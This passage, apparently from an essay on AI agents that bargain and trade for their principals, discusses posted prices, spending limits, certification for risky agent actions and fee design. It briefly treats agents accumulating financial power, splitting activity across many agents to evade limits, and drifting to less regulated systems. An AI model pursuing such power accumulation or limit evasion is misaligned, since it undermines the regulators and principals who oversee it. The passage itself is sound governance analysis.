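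But a standard contract usually leaves the price blank, and Opus beat Haiku on price. A platform could close that gap too by posting a fixed price that each side can only accept or refuse, though some of the possible gains from trade would be lost. Suppose the buyer's and seller's values are each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the posted price is ½. They trade when the buyer's value is above ½ and the seller's is below it, which happens a quarter of the time, and the average gain is then ½. The expected gain is ⅛, or 75 percent of what is possible, compared with 84 percent for the best procedure without a subsidy. The platform would give up nine percentage points of the possible gains to make bargaining skill irrelevant. That may be worthwhile for household goods, where people would rather not haggle anyway. The platform would also need to know roughly what the goods are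 worth and have no incentive to set the price too high.

A spending limit that a principal sets for its own agents protects the principal from expensive mistakes, but it doesn't restrain a wealthy principal, who can choose a high limit. To prevent an agent from accumulating financial power, a regulator or payment company would have to set the limit. It would also have to apply to the principal's agents as a group, since a hundred agents with limits of $50 each can spend $5,000. Hadfield and colleagues observe that current payment protocols standardise how agents pay but don't address the accumulation of power. They also warn that overly strict limits may drive agents to less regulated financial systems.

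Requiring certification for entry would limit the infrastructure's benefits to agents that somebody can hold to account. Hadfield and colleagues want stricter requirements for riskier actions, such as opening a bank account, renting AI chips or synthesising biological materials. An agent swapping books would face almost no checks, while one renting a thousand chips would have to prove who authorised it. This fits the second route well because it puts the checks where a dangerous group would need outside help.

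The requirements also have to stay cheap for small users, or certification will cause the exclusion it should prevent. A $500 fee comes to five cents per deal for a company that makes ten thousand deals a year, but $50 per deal for someone who makes ten, which is more than twice the average price in Project Deal. Charging by the value of the deals, or waiving the fee below some limit, would avoid this. The limit would again have to apply to all of a principal's agents combined, or a large operator could divide its business among many small agents and pay nothing.
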